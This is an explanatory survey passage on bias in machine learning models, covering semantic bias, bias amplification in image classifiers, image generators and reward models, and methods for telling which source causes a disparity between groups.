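An association in a representation matters for prediction only if it affects what a system does, and there is good evidence that it often does not. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2021), Seraphina Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues compared WEAT scores with disparities in tasks such as hate-speech detection and found no reliable relationship. *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (2022), by Ryan Steed and colleagues, studied language models that developers adapt to a task with further training, known as fine-tuning. Reducing bias in a model before fine-tuning made little difference to its disparities afterwards, and the fine-tuning data explained those disparities better. Together with Gonen and Goldberg's finding that debiasing leaves much of the information in place, these results suggest that semantic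 bias may not be a source in its own right. On this view, the disparities come from the labels and examples for the task, and the stereotypes in the representation are mostly incidental.

An association in an embedding can carry over to a classifier's predictions, but often it does not. Suppose the housing office builds its classifier on a ready-made embedding and trains it on a few hundred requests. By chance, polite requests are urgent more often in this small sample, so the classifier learns to add 2 to the log-odds of "urgent" for each unit that a word's vector lies in the "pleasant" direction. Two new requests differ only in the sender's name, and neither name was in the training data. If the embedding places one name at +0.1 in that direction and the other at −0.1, a request that the classifier would otherwise rate 50% likely to be urgent is rated 55% for the first sender and 45% for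 the second. Every label was correct, and the office's sample could have been representative. With many more requests, the classifier would have learned that pleasantness is a poor predictor of urgency, and the names would have stopped affecting its predictions, even though the embedding and its WEAT score were unchanged.

Shah and colleagues list semantic bias separately for two reasons. First, it concerns a population of words in contexts, whereas selection bias concerns people. Even if women wrote half the texts used to train an embedding, those texts could still mention more male doctors than female ones. Similarly, parodies of Black speech approximate the dialect, but their writers may not speak it. Second, developers often use a ready-made embedding without access to its training text, or without the resources to process that text, so they cannot correct the bias at its source. When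 the text is available, researchers can trace associations back to it, and *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) presents a method for doing so.

The reply explains convincingly where bias can enter, but it does not show that the bias will reach the predictions. Shah and colleagues themselves call semantic bias "a unique case" because it acts indirectly, by creating other biases such as over-amplification. A high association score is therefore a reason to test the finished system, not evidence that the system is biased.

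The objection is weaker for large language models that people use without fine-tuning. When an employer asks a chatbot to rank applicants, no task-specific training has changed how the model's stored associations affect its decision. Bui and colleagues' two tasks allow a direct comparison of associations and decisions in this setting. The associations in the adjective task predicted the direction of the decisions for five of the six traits, but often not for friendliness. In most cases where the adjective task showed a significant bias on that trait, the models associated the dialect writer with being unfriendly. In the decision task, the same models tended to treat the dialect writer as friendly, in line with the popular view of dialect speakers in Germany.

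Because the link is unreliable, it can be safer to correct the prediction than the representation. Shah and colleagues describe a 2019 study by Alexey Romanov and others of a classifier that predicts people's occupations. During training, the researchers reduced the correlation between the classifier's predictions and the embeddings of people's names, leaving the embeddings unchanged. This lowered both race and gender bias without making the classifier less accurate.

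## Over-amplification of differences in the training data

A model can widen a difference between groups that is already in its training labels, even if the sample is representative and every label is correct. Shah and colleagues call this over-amplification, and most other authors call it bias amplification. Its condition is

Q(Ŷ|A) ≁ Q(Y|A)

where Q(Y|A) is the distribution of the training labels for each value of the attribute, and Q(Ŷ|A) is the distribution of the model's predictions for similar people. The formula also covers a model that narrows the difference, so the name applies only when the difference grows.

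Over-amplification can create an outcome disparity even when the training data match the ideal distribution. Suppose 70% of older tenants' repair requests and 30% of younger tenants' are urgent, caseworkers labelled them all correctly, and the office accepts those rates as ideal. A model that flags 83% of older tenants' requests and 17% of younger tenants' as urgent widens the gap from 40 percentage points to 66.

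### Women cooking in photographs

*Men Also Like Shopping* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2017) is the best-known demonstration of over-amplification. The study used about 60,000 images from imSitu, a collection of photographs labelled with the activity shown, such as cooking, and with who or what fills each role in it, including the agent, the person doing it. The images covered 212 activities. In the training images of cooking, 67% of the agents were women. The trained model labelled the agent as a woman in 84% of the images it classified as cooking.

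The model scores verbs and roles together, so it can use one to help predict the other. For example, an unclear object in a cook's hand is probably a spatula. The model can also use the verb to predict the agent's gender.

The researchers gave each verb a bias score, the share of its agents who belong to a given gender. Amplification is the score in the model's predictions minus the score in the training data, for whichever gender is more common in the training data. For cooking, it is 0.84 − 0.67, or 0.17. Amplification averaged 0.050 over all verbs and 0.072 over verbs where one gender made up more than 70% of the agents. "Serving" went from 60% women in the training data to 88% in the predictions, and "tuning" went from 88% men to 100%. Cooking is far from typical, since only 46% of the verbs showed any amplification.

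They repeated the study with COCO, a collection of photographs of everyday objects, using captions to identify the gender of the people pictured. The average amplification was 0.036 across 66 kinds of object and 0.081 for the strongly skewed ones.

### Why the most accurate guess exaggerates

Suppose a model has to predict the gender of the cook in 100 photographs, 66 of women and 34 of men. Half the photographs of each gender show the cook clearly, and the model classifies those correctly. The other half don't show the cook's gender. The only information the model has for these is that 66% of cooks are women, and it could use this in two ways.

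| Rule for the unclear photographs | Predicted women | Accuracy | Women misclassified | Men misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always predict "woman" | 83% | 83% | 0% | 50% |
| Predict "woman" at random 66% of the time | 66% | 78% | 17% | 33% |

Always predicting "woman" is right for 33 of the 50 unclear photographs, while guessing randomly in proportion to each gender's share is right for about 28. Empirical risk minimisation therefore favours always predicting "woman", which exaggerates the share of women. This rule also creates an error disparity, because all 17 of its mistakes are on photographs of men.

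The model exaggerates the difference when it turns a probability into a single answer. If it instead output a 66% probability of "woman" for each unclear photograph, its average probability over all 100 would be 66%, with no amplification. A system that can work with probabilities may therefore avoid the problem, but one that has to write a caption or choose a label cannot.

Real photographs give clues of varying strength. Leino, Black and colleagues (2018), in *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification*, worked out how much the best possible classifier exaggerates when the features are independent and normally distributed within each class, with the same spread in both. Let p be the true share of the more common class, and let D be the distance between the two classes' averages, measured in standard deviations. A larger D means clearer clues. The share of cases that the classifier assigns to the more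 common class is

1 − (1 − p)Φ(β + D/2) − pΦ(β − D/2), where β = −ln(p / (1 − p)) / D

and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The formula gives these predicted shares.

| True share of the more common class | Weak clues (D = 0.5) | Moderate clues (D = 1) | Strong clues (D = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 80% | 68% | 62% |
| 70% | 96% | 83% | 73% |
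| 80% | over 99% | 94% | 84% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 99% | 94% |

Leino and colleagues call this kind of amplification unavoidable, since any classifier that exaggerates less will also be less accurate. They found a similar pattern in real diabetes records, where 66% of cases were in the more common class and D was 1.15. A simple classifier over-predicted that class by 8 percentage points, compared with about 9 from the formula.

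The formula describes one set of cases with two classes. It also applies to differences between groups if the model can identify each person's group, because the model then exaggerates the more common answer within each group. In the tenant example at the start of this section, where the clues are moderate, 70% becomes 83% for older tenants and 30% becomes 17% for younger ones.

The gap does not always grow. If 20% of older tenants' requests and 10% of younger tenants' are urgent, the same model flags about 6% and 0.8%. The gap falls from 10 percentage points to about 5, but the ratio between the groups rises from 2 to about 8. This counts as amplification if one divides the rates, but not if one subtracts them, as most measures do.

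### Many weak features

Leino and colleagues also found a kind of amplification that developers can avoid. Suppose a few words, such as "flood", are strong evidence that a repair request is urgent, and a few others are strong evidence that it is not. Another 200 words are slightly more common in urgent requests, and hardly any are slightly more common in non-urgent ones. With too few training examples, the fitting procedure tends to give each of the 200 words a little too much weight. Each error is small, but they all make a request seem more urgent. An ordinary request will contain several of these words by chance, and their combined weight can cause the model to classify it as urgent.

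Over-amplification can happen even if exactly half the requests are urgent, when the best possible classifier would show none. Leino and colleagues showed this with artificial data in which the two classes were equally common but most of the weak features pointed towards one of them. The more weak features there were, the more the model over-predicted that class, and the effect shrank as the training set grew.

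The bias came partly from how the models were trained. Linear classifiers trained by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the parameters in small steps using a few examples at a time, all showed the same bias. A support vector machine, a common type of linear classifier, showed the bias when trained this way but showed little of it when trained by another method.

The remedy was to remove the weaker features, those with less influence on the predictions, as long as accuracy on the training data did not fall. One model labelled photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or not. Removing weak features from its last layer cut its over-prediction from 7.7 points to 0.2, and its accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate cancer dataset, over-prediction fell from 47 points to 10, and accuracy rose from 53% to 90%. On a colon cancer dataset, over-prediction fell only from 23.1 points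 to 22.6.

These results concern over-predicting a class, not treating groups differently. Over-prediction matters for groups when the class is itself a group, as in predicting gender, or when the weak features are more common in one group's data. If older tenants use more of the 200 words, the model will flag their ordinary requests more often.

### Model size, training time and amount of data

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) created artificial groups so that they could control the bias exactly. They sorted small photographs of 100 kinds of object into two arbitrary classes, positive and negative, and inverted some of the images. The inverted images formed one group and the rest formed the other. In one version, they inverted 20% of the positive images and 80% of the negative ones, so inversion was a useful but imperfect clue to the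 class. They trained many models in each condition and measured how much more strongly inversion was related to the predictions than to the true classes.

- **Bias in the data.** There was no amplification when inversion was unrelated to the class, and a perfect relationship left nothing to amplify. In between, amplification generally grew with the bias until the bias was nearly at its maximum.
- **Model size.** Medium-sized models amplified the bias least. Hall and colleagues suggest that small models rely on inversion because it is easy to detect, while large ones can learn both the object and the inversion and use the second to become more confident.
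- **Amount of data.** Beyond a certain point, more training data reduced amplification. Very small training sets also produced little, probably because the models failed to learn the bias in the first place.
- **Training time.** Amplification was strongest early in training, then declined as the models learned to recognise the objects, and rose slightly near the end.

The early peak depended on whether the group or the class was easier to recognise. When the researchers swapped the two, so that the model predicted whether an image was inverted and the type of object was the group, the model reduced the bias early in training. They then blended pairs of photographs, one showing the class and the other the group. Models amplified the bias when the group's photograph was much more visible and reduced it when the class's photograph was. This fits the cooking example, in which the model relies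 on what it learned about cooks in general when the person is not clearly visible.

A developer can reduce amplification by adjusting the same settings that affect accuracy, but the best values for each may differ. Hall and colleagues varied weight decay, a penalty that keeps a model's parameters small. Accuracy was highest at a value of 0.00019, while amplification was lowest at 0.00052. These findings all come from image classifiers with two classes and two artificial groups, and the best model size will not carry over to other tasks.

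Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, use the term for differences in error instead of differences in predictions. They compare one model trained on both groups with two models trained on one group each:

amplification = gap in error between groups with one shared model / gap in error with separate models

If separate models have average errors of 10 and 14, and a shared model has errors of 9 and 17, the gap grows from 4 to 8, a ratio of 2. A ratio above 1 means that sharing a model widened the gap.

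The theory covers linear models whose number of parameters can vary, a simplified version of neural networks. It predicts that sharing a model can widen the gap even if both groups are the same size and no feature is misleadingly related to the outcome. In one set of experiments, models with more parameters than training examples usually widened the gap, and smaller models usually narrowed it. With short training or a strong penalty on large parameters, the ratio stayed near 1.

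This need not contradict Hall and colleagues' finding that amplification peaks early in training, because the two studies measured different things. A model that has learned very little may base its predictions on group membership, yet its error rates may differ only about as much as those of two separate models. "Less amplification" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether it refers to predictions or errors.

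A shared model can also help. In a test with red and green handwritten digits, the researchers deliberately mislabeled 5% of the red digits and 25% of the green ones. A model trained only on green digits did much worse than one trained only on red digits. A model trained on both colors did about equally well on each, because what it learned from the cleaner red labels also applied to the green digits.

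### Corpus-level constraints

Zhao and colleagues reduced amplification after training by adding constraints on the predictions for the whole test set. For each verb, the predicted share of men had to be within 0.05 of the share in the training data. No single photograph can meet or break such a rule, so the method works on all of them together:

1. The model predicts a verb and an agent for every photograph.
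2. The method calculates the predicted share of men for each verb.
3. If the share for a verb is outside its limits, the method slightly lowers the score of the over-predicted combination, such as "cooking" with a woman, in every photograph.
4. The model predicts again with the new scores, and the process repeats up to 100 times.

The method first changes the predictions where "woman" scored only slightly higher than the alternative, so it can reduce accuracy less than random guessing did in the earlier example.

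| Test set | Average amplification before | After | Reduction | Accuracy score before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imSitu (verbs) | 0.042 | 0.025 | 40.5% | 24.14% | 24.01% |
| COCO (objects) | 0.040 | 0.021 | 47.5% | 45.40% | 45.38% |

Accuracy hardly changed, but much of the amplification remained. The predicted share of women among cooks fell only from 84% to 80%, still well above the 67% in the training data.

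The method also needs a large batch of cases at once, so a system that handles requests one at a time cannot use it directly. Its target is the share found in the training data, so if 67% is itself the result of a skewed collection of photographs, the constraints will at best restore that skew. A developer can replace the training share with an ideal one, but must first decide what the ideal is.

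### Measuring amplification and its direction

The cooking score compares pairs of predictions with pairs of training labels, so it cannot show whether the model predicts women too often in photographs of cooking or cooking too often in photographs of women. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, separate these two errors. They write A→T when a person's attribute affects the predicted task, such as the activity or object, and T→A when the task affects the predicted attribute. The arrows describe patterns in the errors, not their causes.

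Their reanalysis of Zhao and colleagues' COCO predictions shows why the direction of amplification matters. Men appeared in 70% of the images with keyboards in the data, but in 83% of those in the model's predictions. The model detected keyboards too rarely in images of men, at a rate of 0.20% compared with a true rate of 0.32%. In images that contained a keyboard, it predicted a man 78% of the time instead of 70%. The fault was therefore in predicting gender, and work on the keyboard detector would not have fixed it.

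The original score could also misidentify the stereotype. Men appeared in 56% of the images with ovens, so the score linked ovens with men. But COCO has about 2.5 times as many images of men as of women, so ovens appear disproportionately with women. The model under-predicted men with ovens, which exaggerates that association, but the score showed a reduction of 0.10.

For each group a and task t, the directional measure takes one of two differences:

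A→T: P(task predicted | true group is a) − P(task present | true group is a)

T→A: P(group a predicted | task present) − P(true group is a | task present)

The measure keeps the sign of the difference if the group and task occur together more often than they would by chance, and reverses it if they occur together less often. It then averages the results over all pairs. Suppose 30 of 40 women and 10 of 40 men in a set of photographs are painting, and a model predicts painting for 34 of the women and 8 of the men. The differences are +0.10 for women and −0.05 for men. Reversing the sign for men gives an average A→T amplification of 0.075.

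The A→T measure matches the definition at the start of this section, with the task as Y. T→A amplification can occur only if the system predicts people's attributes. Wang and Russakovsky argue that few systems need to do this, since a caption generator, for example, could write "person".

They also found a much simpler way to lower the original score on COCO. The model predicted "man" for 75.6% of the images, although only 71.2% showed men. Changing the threshold so that the model predicted men at the correct overall rate cut the average amplification from 0.040 to 0.001, whereas the corpus-level constraints had cut it to 0.021. Much of the measured amplification on COCO therefore came from a general tendency to predict "man". They did not repeat this test on imSitu, so it does not explain the cooking result.

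A model with a score of only 0.001 may still amplify bias, because increases for some objects can cancel out decreases for others. In *Men Also Do Laundry*, Zhao, Andrews and Xiang (2023) trained a model whose score was close to zero, although its bias had risen by 0.61 on one feature and fallen by 0.60 on another. They therefore average the absolute values of the changes.

Models can also amplify differences in how often combinations of features occur with each group. In the imSitu image dataset, "unloading" and "indoors" are each more common with men, but unloading indoors is more common with women, who tend to be pictured with laundry or dishes. Balancing each feature separately would not remove this pattern. In an artificial dataset where each of three features was evenly split between two groups, one pair of features occurred with the first group 80% of the time. This rose to 99% in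 the model's predictions, but measures based on single features showed no amplification. In tests on photographs, some methods that reduced amplification for single features increased it for combinations.

Balanced labels can hide amplification in another way. Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024), in *DPA*, give the example of a dataset where half the cooks are women, but most of the women wear hairnets and most of the men do not. If nobody has labelled the hairnets, the data appear balanced, yet a model can still learn to associate hairnets with women and cooking. Their measure tests how well a second model can predict the task from people's gender, using first the true task labels and then the original model's predictions:

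(predictability from the model's output − predictability from the true labels) / (sum of the two)

Before the comparison, they add random errors to the true labels until the labels are as inaccurate as the model's predictions. If the second model is right 60% of the time with the true labels and 75% with the predictions, the result is 0.15 / 1.35, or 0.11. Dividing by the sum keeps the result between −1 and 1, but makes a small absolute change look large when the starting value is low. The T→A version swaps task and gender.

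This is how Tokas and colleagues compare their measure with the earlier ones.

| Measure | Separates the two directions | Works on balanced data | Can show a reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues (2017) | no | no | yes |
| Wang and Russakovsky | yes | no | yes |
| Zhao, Andrews and Xiang | yes | yes | no |
| Tokas and colleagues | yes | yes | yes |

A single measurement of bias amplification can be misleading, whichever metric is used. Wang and Russakovsky trained each of three types of image model five times, changing only the random starting conditions. The types ranked consistently by accuracy, but amplification varied so much between runs that they could not say which type amplified bias least. Of the 48 recent fairness papers they surveyed, 25 reported results without any estimate of this uncertainty.

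A system can be unfair even if it amplifies differences very little. Wang and Russakovsky found almost no amplification in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending, but its rate of false alarms differed greatly between two racial groups at all realistic thresholds. A measure that treats the training labels as correct also cannot detect bias in those labels, such as the arrest records discussed in the section on label bias.

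Some tasks have no correct answers to compare predictions with. Wang and Russakovsky had a version of BERT fill in missing pronouns in sentences about occupations, and compared the same output with different baselines. T→A amplification was 0.137 relative to an equal split between "he" and "she", 0.037 relative to English Wikipedia, which was part of BERT's training data, and −0.125 relative to US employment statistics. Only the Wikipedia figure compares the output with training data, and it covers only part of that data. The other two compare the output with possible ideals.

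### Image generators

Image generators seem to amplify stereotypes strongly. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compares images that Stable Diffusion generated from written prompts with images in LAION, the public collection of captioned web images used to train the model. Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training images but only 10% in the generated ones. The paper measures amplification as the increase in distance from an even split between men and women. For engineers, that distance rose from 25 to 40 percentage points, an amplification of 15 points. Across 62 occupations and four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", the average amplification was 12.57 points.

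They then asked whether the captions and prompts were comparable. About 60% of the captions mentioned gender, and they did so more often when the person's gender was unusual for the occupation. Captions mentioned the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. The prompts never mentioned gender. Among training images of engineers whose captions also left out gender, only 10% showed women, the same share as in the generated images. Captions and prompts also differed in meaning. "President" in a caption could refer to the head of a company or a local association, but the generator mostly produced images of heads of state.

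The researchers repeated the comparison with captions that were more like the prompts, and finally used the captions themselves as prompts.

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Prompts against all captions naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Prompts against captions without gender words | 8.66 |
| Prompts against the most similar captions | 6.76 |
| Prompts against similar captions without gender words | 4.35 |
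| Captions used as prompts | 0.68 |
| Captions without gender words used as prompts | 2.05 |

The figure of 0.68 understates the generator's amplification, because a caption that mentions a woman practically specifies the gender of the person in the image. The figure of 2.05 is a fairer measure and is still small, so most of the apparent amplification came from comparing different kinds of text. The unexplained remainder depends on the prompt's wording. With similar captions and no gender words, amplification was 1.11 points for "A photo of the face of" and 8.72 for "A portrait photo of".

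This finding changes the explanation for the amplification, but people who type "engineer" still get images that are 90% men. Caption writers tend to state gender only when it is unexpected, as in "male nurse", so the generator has learned that an engineer of unstated gender is usually a man. Rewriting the captions to mention gender equally often for men and women, or not at all, would address this cause, while correcting the fitting process might not.

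A trained image generator's settings also affect how much it amplifies bias. Diffusion models such as Stable Diffusion start with random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) kept trained diffusion models fixed and changed only how they generated images.

One important setting is guidance, which makes the image follow the prompt more closely. At each step, the model calculates one adjustment with the prompt and another without it, and then exaggerates the difference:

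adjustment used = adjustment with prompt + w × (adjustment with prompt − adjustment without prompt)

Suppose, as an idealised case, that women make up half of all images but 30% of images of lawyers. With w = 0, 30% of the generated lawyers are women. With w = 1, the odds that a generated lawyer is a woman are squared, from 3/7 to 9/49, so the share of women falls to about 16%. Roos and colleagues observed an effect in the same direction in practice. With the same model, low guidance combined with few steps produced less bias than the training data, and high guidance produced more.

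The number of steps also affected the bias. When Stable Diffusion was given the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer", the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7% as the number of steps increased. Image quality soon stopped improving with more steps, while the bias continued to grow, so a moderate number of steps might reduce bias with little loss of quality. Adding random noise during generation tended to increase the bias, although the researchers had expected it to produce more of the rarer combinations.

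Roos and colleagues did not know the comparable share of men among lawyers in Stable Diffusion's training data, for the reasons Seshadri and colleagues had given. The lawyer result therefore shows that the settings change the bias, but it doesn't show that they amplify it beyond the data. Evidence of such amplification comes from smaller models trained on artificially biased data, such as digits on coloured backgrounds. Some researchers use this amplification to reduce bias. *Diffusing DeBias* (2025) describes training a diffusion model on biased images so that it produces even more biased ones, which then help to remove bias from a classifier.

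### Preference models and language models

Preference models, which include the reward models described in the section on label bias, can turn a slight tendency among annotators into a strong one. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. The study shows how a model can come to rely too heavily on a cue in its training data, but it does not measure differences between groups of people, because all five features are properties of texts.

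The researchers rewrote answers to add one feature at a time while keeping the rest as similar as possible, and collected human judgements on 100 pairs for each feature. On average across the features, the amount of a feature in an answer had a correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a strong reward model's choices. The models tested, which also included commercial language models acting as judges, disagreed with the majority of people on 39.4% of the pairs.

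The training data explain some of this. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer contained jargon, annotators chose it 54.4% of the time. The reward models learned a much stronger preference for jargon and disagreed with people on more than half of the jargon test pairs. The evidence for amplification is weaker for lists. Annotators preferred the answer with a list in 65.5% of the relevant training pairs, and the models did so in 89.5% of the test pairs. But people also preferred lists far more often in the test pairs, where little else differed between the answers, and the models' preference was about as strong as theirs.

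A reward model can exaggerate a preference even if it has learned the annotators' rate perfectly. Suppose annotators prefer an answer with a list to an otherwise equal answer without one 65.5% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the list adds ln(0.655/0.345), or 0.64, to the answer's score. A system that always chooses the higher-scoring answer will then choose the one with the list every time. A classifier that always predicts "woman" for an unclear photograph of a cook exaggerates in the same way.

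As a remedy, Bharadwaj and colleagues gave the reward models extra training pairs in which the worse answer had an added feature. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with almost no change on a general test of reward models. Disagreement fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

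The way a language model chooses words can have the same effect as a classifier's threshold. Suppose a model has learned from its training text that the next word after "The nurse said that" is "she" 66% of the time and "he" 34% of the time. If it picks words at random with these probabilities, it will reproduce the training rate. If it always picks the most probable word, it will write "she" every time. A common setting called temperature can produce rates in between. At a temperature of 0.5, the model squares the probabilities and rescales them to sum to one, so "she" appears 79% of the time. Two products built on the same model can therefore differ in how much they amplify a stereotype.

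Amplification is much harder to show in commercial language models because their developers do not publish the training data. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' tests, commercial models acting as judges preferred flattering answers in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people did so in about half. The models were therefore more biased towards flattery than the people in the study, but the preference may have been just as strong in the training data, or a later stage of training may have added it. Similarly, a comparison with human attitudes can show that a model has more of the dialect prejudice described in the previous section than people do, but only a comparison with its training data can show that the model amplified what it learned.

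## How to tell which source is at work

Suppose a moderation model flags 10% of group A's posts as hateful and 19% of group B's. These figures are not enough to tell whether the model is biased or, if it is, why. The cause matters because the remedies differ. Shah and colleagues end their paper with a checklist that pairs each source with a remedy, such as retraining annotators for label bias or stratified sampling for selection bias, but it gives no procedure for identifying the source.

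### Five explanations for the same figures

Suppose each group has written 1,000 posts, and the model flags 100 from group A and 190 from group B. Any of the following could produce those numbers.

- With selection bias, 100 posts in each group are hateful and every label is correct, but the training data contain very few posts from group B. The model has not learned the group's harmless slang, so it also flags 90 harmless posts.
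- With label bias, 100 posts in each group are hateful and the training data include plenty from group B. The annotators mistook a friendly greeting for an insult, as in the earlier example of hateful posts, and the model learned their mistake.
- With textual bias, 100 posts in each group are hateful, and both the sample and the labels are sound. One word appears as an insult in all 100 of group A's hateful posts and as a greeting in 90 of group B's harmless ones. Of the 190 posts with that word, 100 are hateful, so a model that cannot tell the groups apart does best by flagging them all.
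- With over-amplification, 120 of group A's posts and 150 of group B's are hateful, and the labels are correct. The model widens a gap of 3 percentage points to 9, perhaps because group B uses more words that are weak evidence of hate.
- With a real difference, 100 of group A's posts and 190 of group B's are hateful, and the model is right about all of them.

Four tests can help separate these explanations. A developer can compare the model's predictions with the labels on posts held out of training. People who know group B's dialect can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels or the model's output. The developer can retrain the model with additional, correctly labelled posts from group B. The developer can also rewrite group B's posts in group A's dialect, without changing the content, and see whether the model still flags them.

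| Explanation | Held-out labels for group B | Does relabelling change the labels? | After adding correctly labelled posts from B | After rewriting B's posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selection bias | 10% hateful | no | fewer false flags | fewer false flags |
| Label bias | 19% hateful | yes | fewer false flags | fewer false flags |
| Textual bias (usage difference) | 10% hateful | no | errors may move to group A | fewer false flags |
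| Over-amplification | 15% hateful | no | the gap may shrink | depends on the cues |
| Real difference | 19% hateful | no | no change | usually no change |

### Tests that confuse two sources

Comparing predictions with held-out labels is the easiest test, and it divides the explanations into two sets. If the labels also show 19% for group B, the cause is either label bias or a real difference, and relabelling can distinguish them. If the labels show less than 19%, the cause could be over-amplification, selection bias or textual bias.

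Adding correctly labelled posts can make label bias look like selection bias. If the old data contain 90 mislabelled greetings and the developer adds 200 correctly labelled ones, the model will learn that the greeting is harmless, even though a shortage of posts was never the problem. The developer can check by training two models on the same extra posts, one with labels from the original annotators and one with labels from people who know the dialect. If both improve, posts from group B were scarce. If only the second improves, the original labels were wrong.

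The same test can also appear to fix a usage difference. Suppose the training data have the same mix as the posts above, and the developer adds 200 more posts from group B, of which 18 contain the ambiguous greeting. The greeting now appears in 108 harmless posts and 100 hateful ones, so the model makes the fewest errors by never flagging it. Group B's flag rate falls from 19% to 10%, but the model now misses every hateful post from group A. The developer therefore has to check the errors in both groups.

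Rewriting posts shows that wording affects the model's decision, but not how the model came to depend on it. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) analyses a similar test, in which researchers change whether a job application seems to come from a man or a woman. For a model trained on biased labels, the change in score depends on three quantities: the change that would occur with true labels, how much the labels favour one group, and how strongly the representation reveals the applicant's gender. The first can be nonzero, so a model can fail the test even if its labels are unbiased. It can also fail when the groups really differ. If posts in one dialect are in fact hateful more often, the model may use the dialect as a clue in borderline cases.

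Semantic bias is particularly hard to distinguish from a shortage of data, because a classifier with enough examples can learn to ignore a stereotype in its embedding. A developer can test for it by retraining the classifier on the same posts and labels with a different embedding. If rewriting the posts no longer changes the decisions, the first embedding was at least part of the cause.

### Why more data helps some models and not others

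*A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm* (Suresh and Guttag, 2021) describes two imaginary colleagues at a hospital. One builds a model to detect heart attacks and finds that it misses more of them in women than in men. She adds records of women who had heart attacks and retrains the model, which then performs better for women. The other builds a model that rates applicants for laboratory jobs and finds that it recommends few women. He also collects more data on women, but the model's behaviour does not change, because its labels are ratings that people gave to earlier applicants and the new data contain the same prejudice as the old.

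A developer cannot diagnose label bias solely from a model's failure to improve after retraining. In the depression study described earlier, retraining on Black users' own posts did not help either, probably because the measured features revealed less about depression in that group. The developer therefore needs to know what kind of error more data can remove.

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's expected error into three parts:

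error = noise + bias + variance

Noise is the error that even the best possible model would make with the available features. Bias, in the statistical sense used here, is the error from the gap between the best possible prediction and the model's average prediction over many training sets. Variance is the error that arises because each training set produces a somewhat different model. The difference in error between two groups is the sum of the differences in these three parts.

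Suppose the housing office predicts how many days each repair will take and measures the squared error.

| Tenants | Noise | Bias | Variance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| older | 4 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| younger | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 |

The gap is 12, of which 8 comes from bias and 4 from variance. Unlimited data of the same kind would remove the variance for both groups and leave a gap of 8. The office would need a more flexible model to reduce the remaining gap. If that gap came from noise, the office would need new features, such as the age of the boiler. For yes-or-no predictions, the formula needs extra weights because random variation sometimes turns a wrong answer into a right one.

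### Learning curves

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as its training set grows. Chen and colleagues assume that, for large enough training sets, the error for each group follows

error = αn^(−β) + δ

where n is the number of examples from the group, α and β determine how fast the error falls, and δ is the error that would remain with unlimited data. A developer can train the model on random subsets of different sizes, fit the curve and extend it. Here are two invented groups for which the model is equally inaccurate at first.

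| Examples from the group | Error, first group | Error, second group |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 30% |
| 400 | 20% | 27.5% |
| 1,600 | 15% | 26.3% |
| 10,000 | 12% | 25.5% |
| unlimited | 10% | 25% |

Collecting more data is a good remedy for the first group and a poor one for the second.

Chen and colleagues applied this method to US census data, predicting whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of women and 38.8% of men with high incomes. Among people without high incomes, it wrongly predicted one for 11.1% of men and 3.3% of women. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people had cut the gap in missed high earners by 40%. The fitted curves predicted that unlimited data would reduce that gap to about 4 percentage points but leave the gap in false positives at about 8 points, roughly what it was already.

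Chen and colleagues then looked for groups in which the disparity was especially large. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-income women but only 15.7% of high-income men. In other occupations the figures were 54.3% and 46.1%. They suggest that the features explain managers' pay better for men than for women, and that more detailed job categories might help. When predicting book ratings from reviews, the model had a squared error of 0.358 for books by women and 0.224 for books by men. There the curves suggested that more reviews of women's books could eliminate the gap.

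The floor of a learning curve combines noise with any remaining bias, so a developer cannot tell from a flat curve whether they need a better model or better features. *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction* (2023) points out that researchers often cannot estimate either part directly, because they do not know the best possible classifier. In the census data, three methods gave upper limits of 4%, 19% and 29% on the noise for men. Comparing two models on the same data is easier, because the noise is the same for both. If the more flexible model has a lower floor, bias caused part of the other model's error.

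Medical images provide an example of noise. Petersen and colleagues describe a 2020 study in which Agostina Larrazabal and others tested models that detect diseases in chest X-rays. For some conditions, such as a collapsed lung, a model trained only on X-rays of women was still less accurate for women than for men. Petersen and colleagues suggest that breast tissue may obscure part of the image. If so, collecting more X-rays of women would not close the gap, but a different kind of measurement might.

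The same experiment could show why speech recognition makes more errors for some groups of speakers, which the audits left unexplained. Researchers could train one recogniser on increasing amounts of African American English and plot its errors for each group. If the curves converged, the gap would come from a shortage of recordings. If they levelled off at different error rates, the system would need a different design or additional information.

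All of this depends on accurate test labels. Chen and colleagues explicitly leave historical bias in labels out of their analysis. If the test labels are biased, a learning curve can be as misleading as the accuracy scores in the earlier example of hateful posts.

### Biased labels or a real difference

If 19% of group B's posts and 10% of group A's are labeled positive, we cannot tell from the data alone whether the annotators were prejudiced or the groups differ. Either explanation can produce the same posts with the same labels, so any method that uses only those posts and labels will give the same answer in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Statisticians call this an identification problem, and more data of the same kind cannot solve it.

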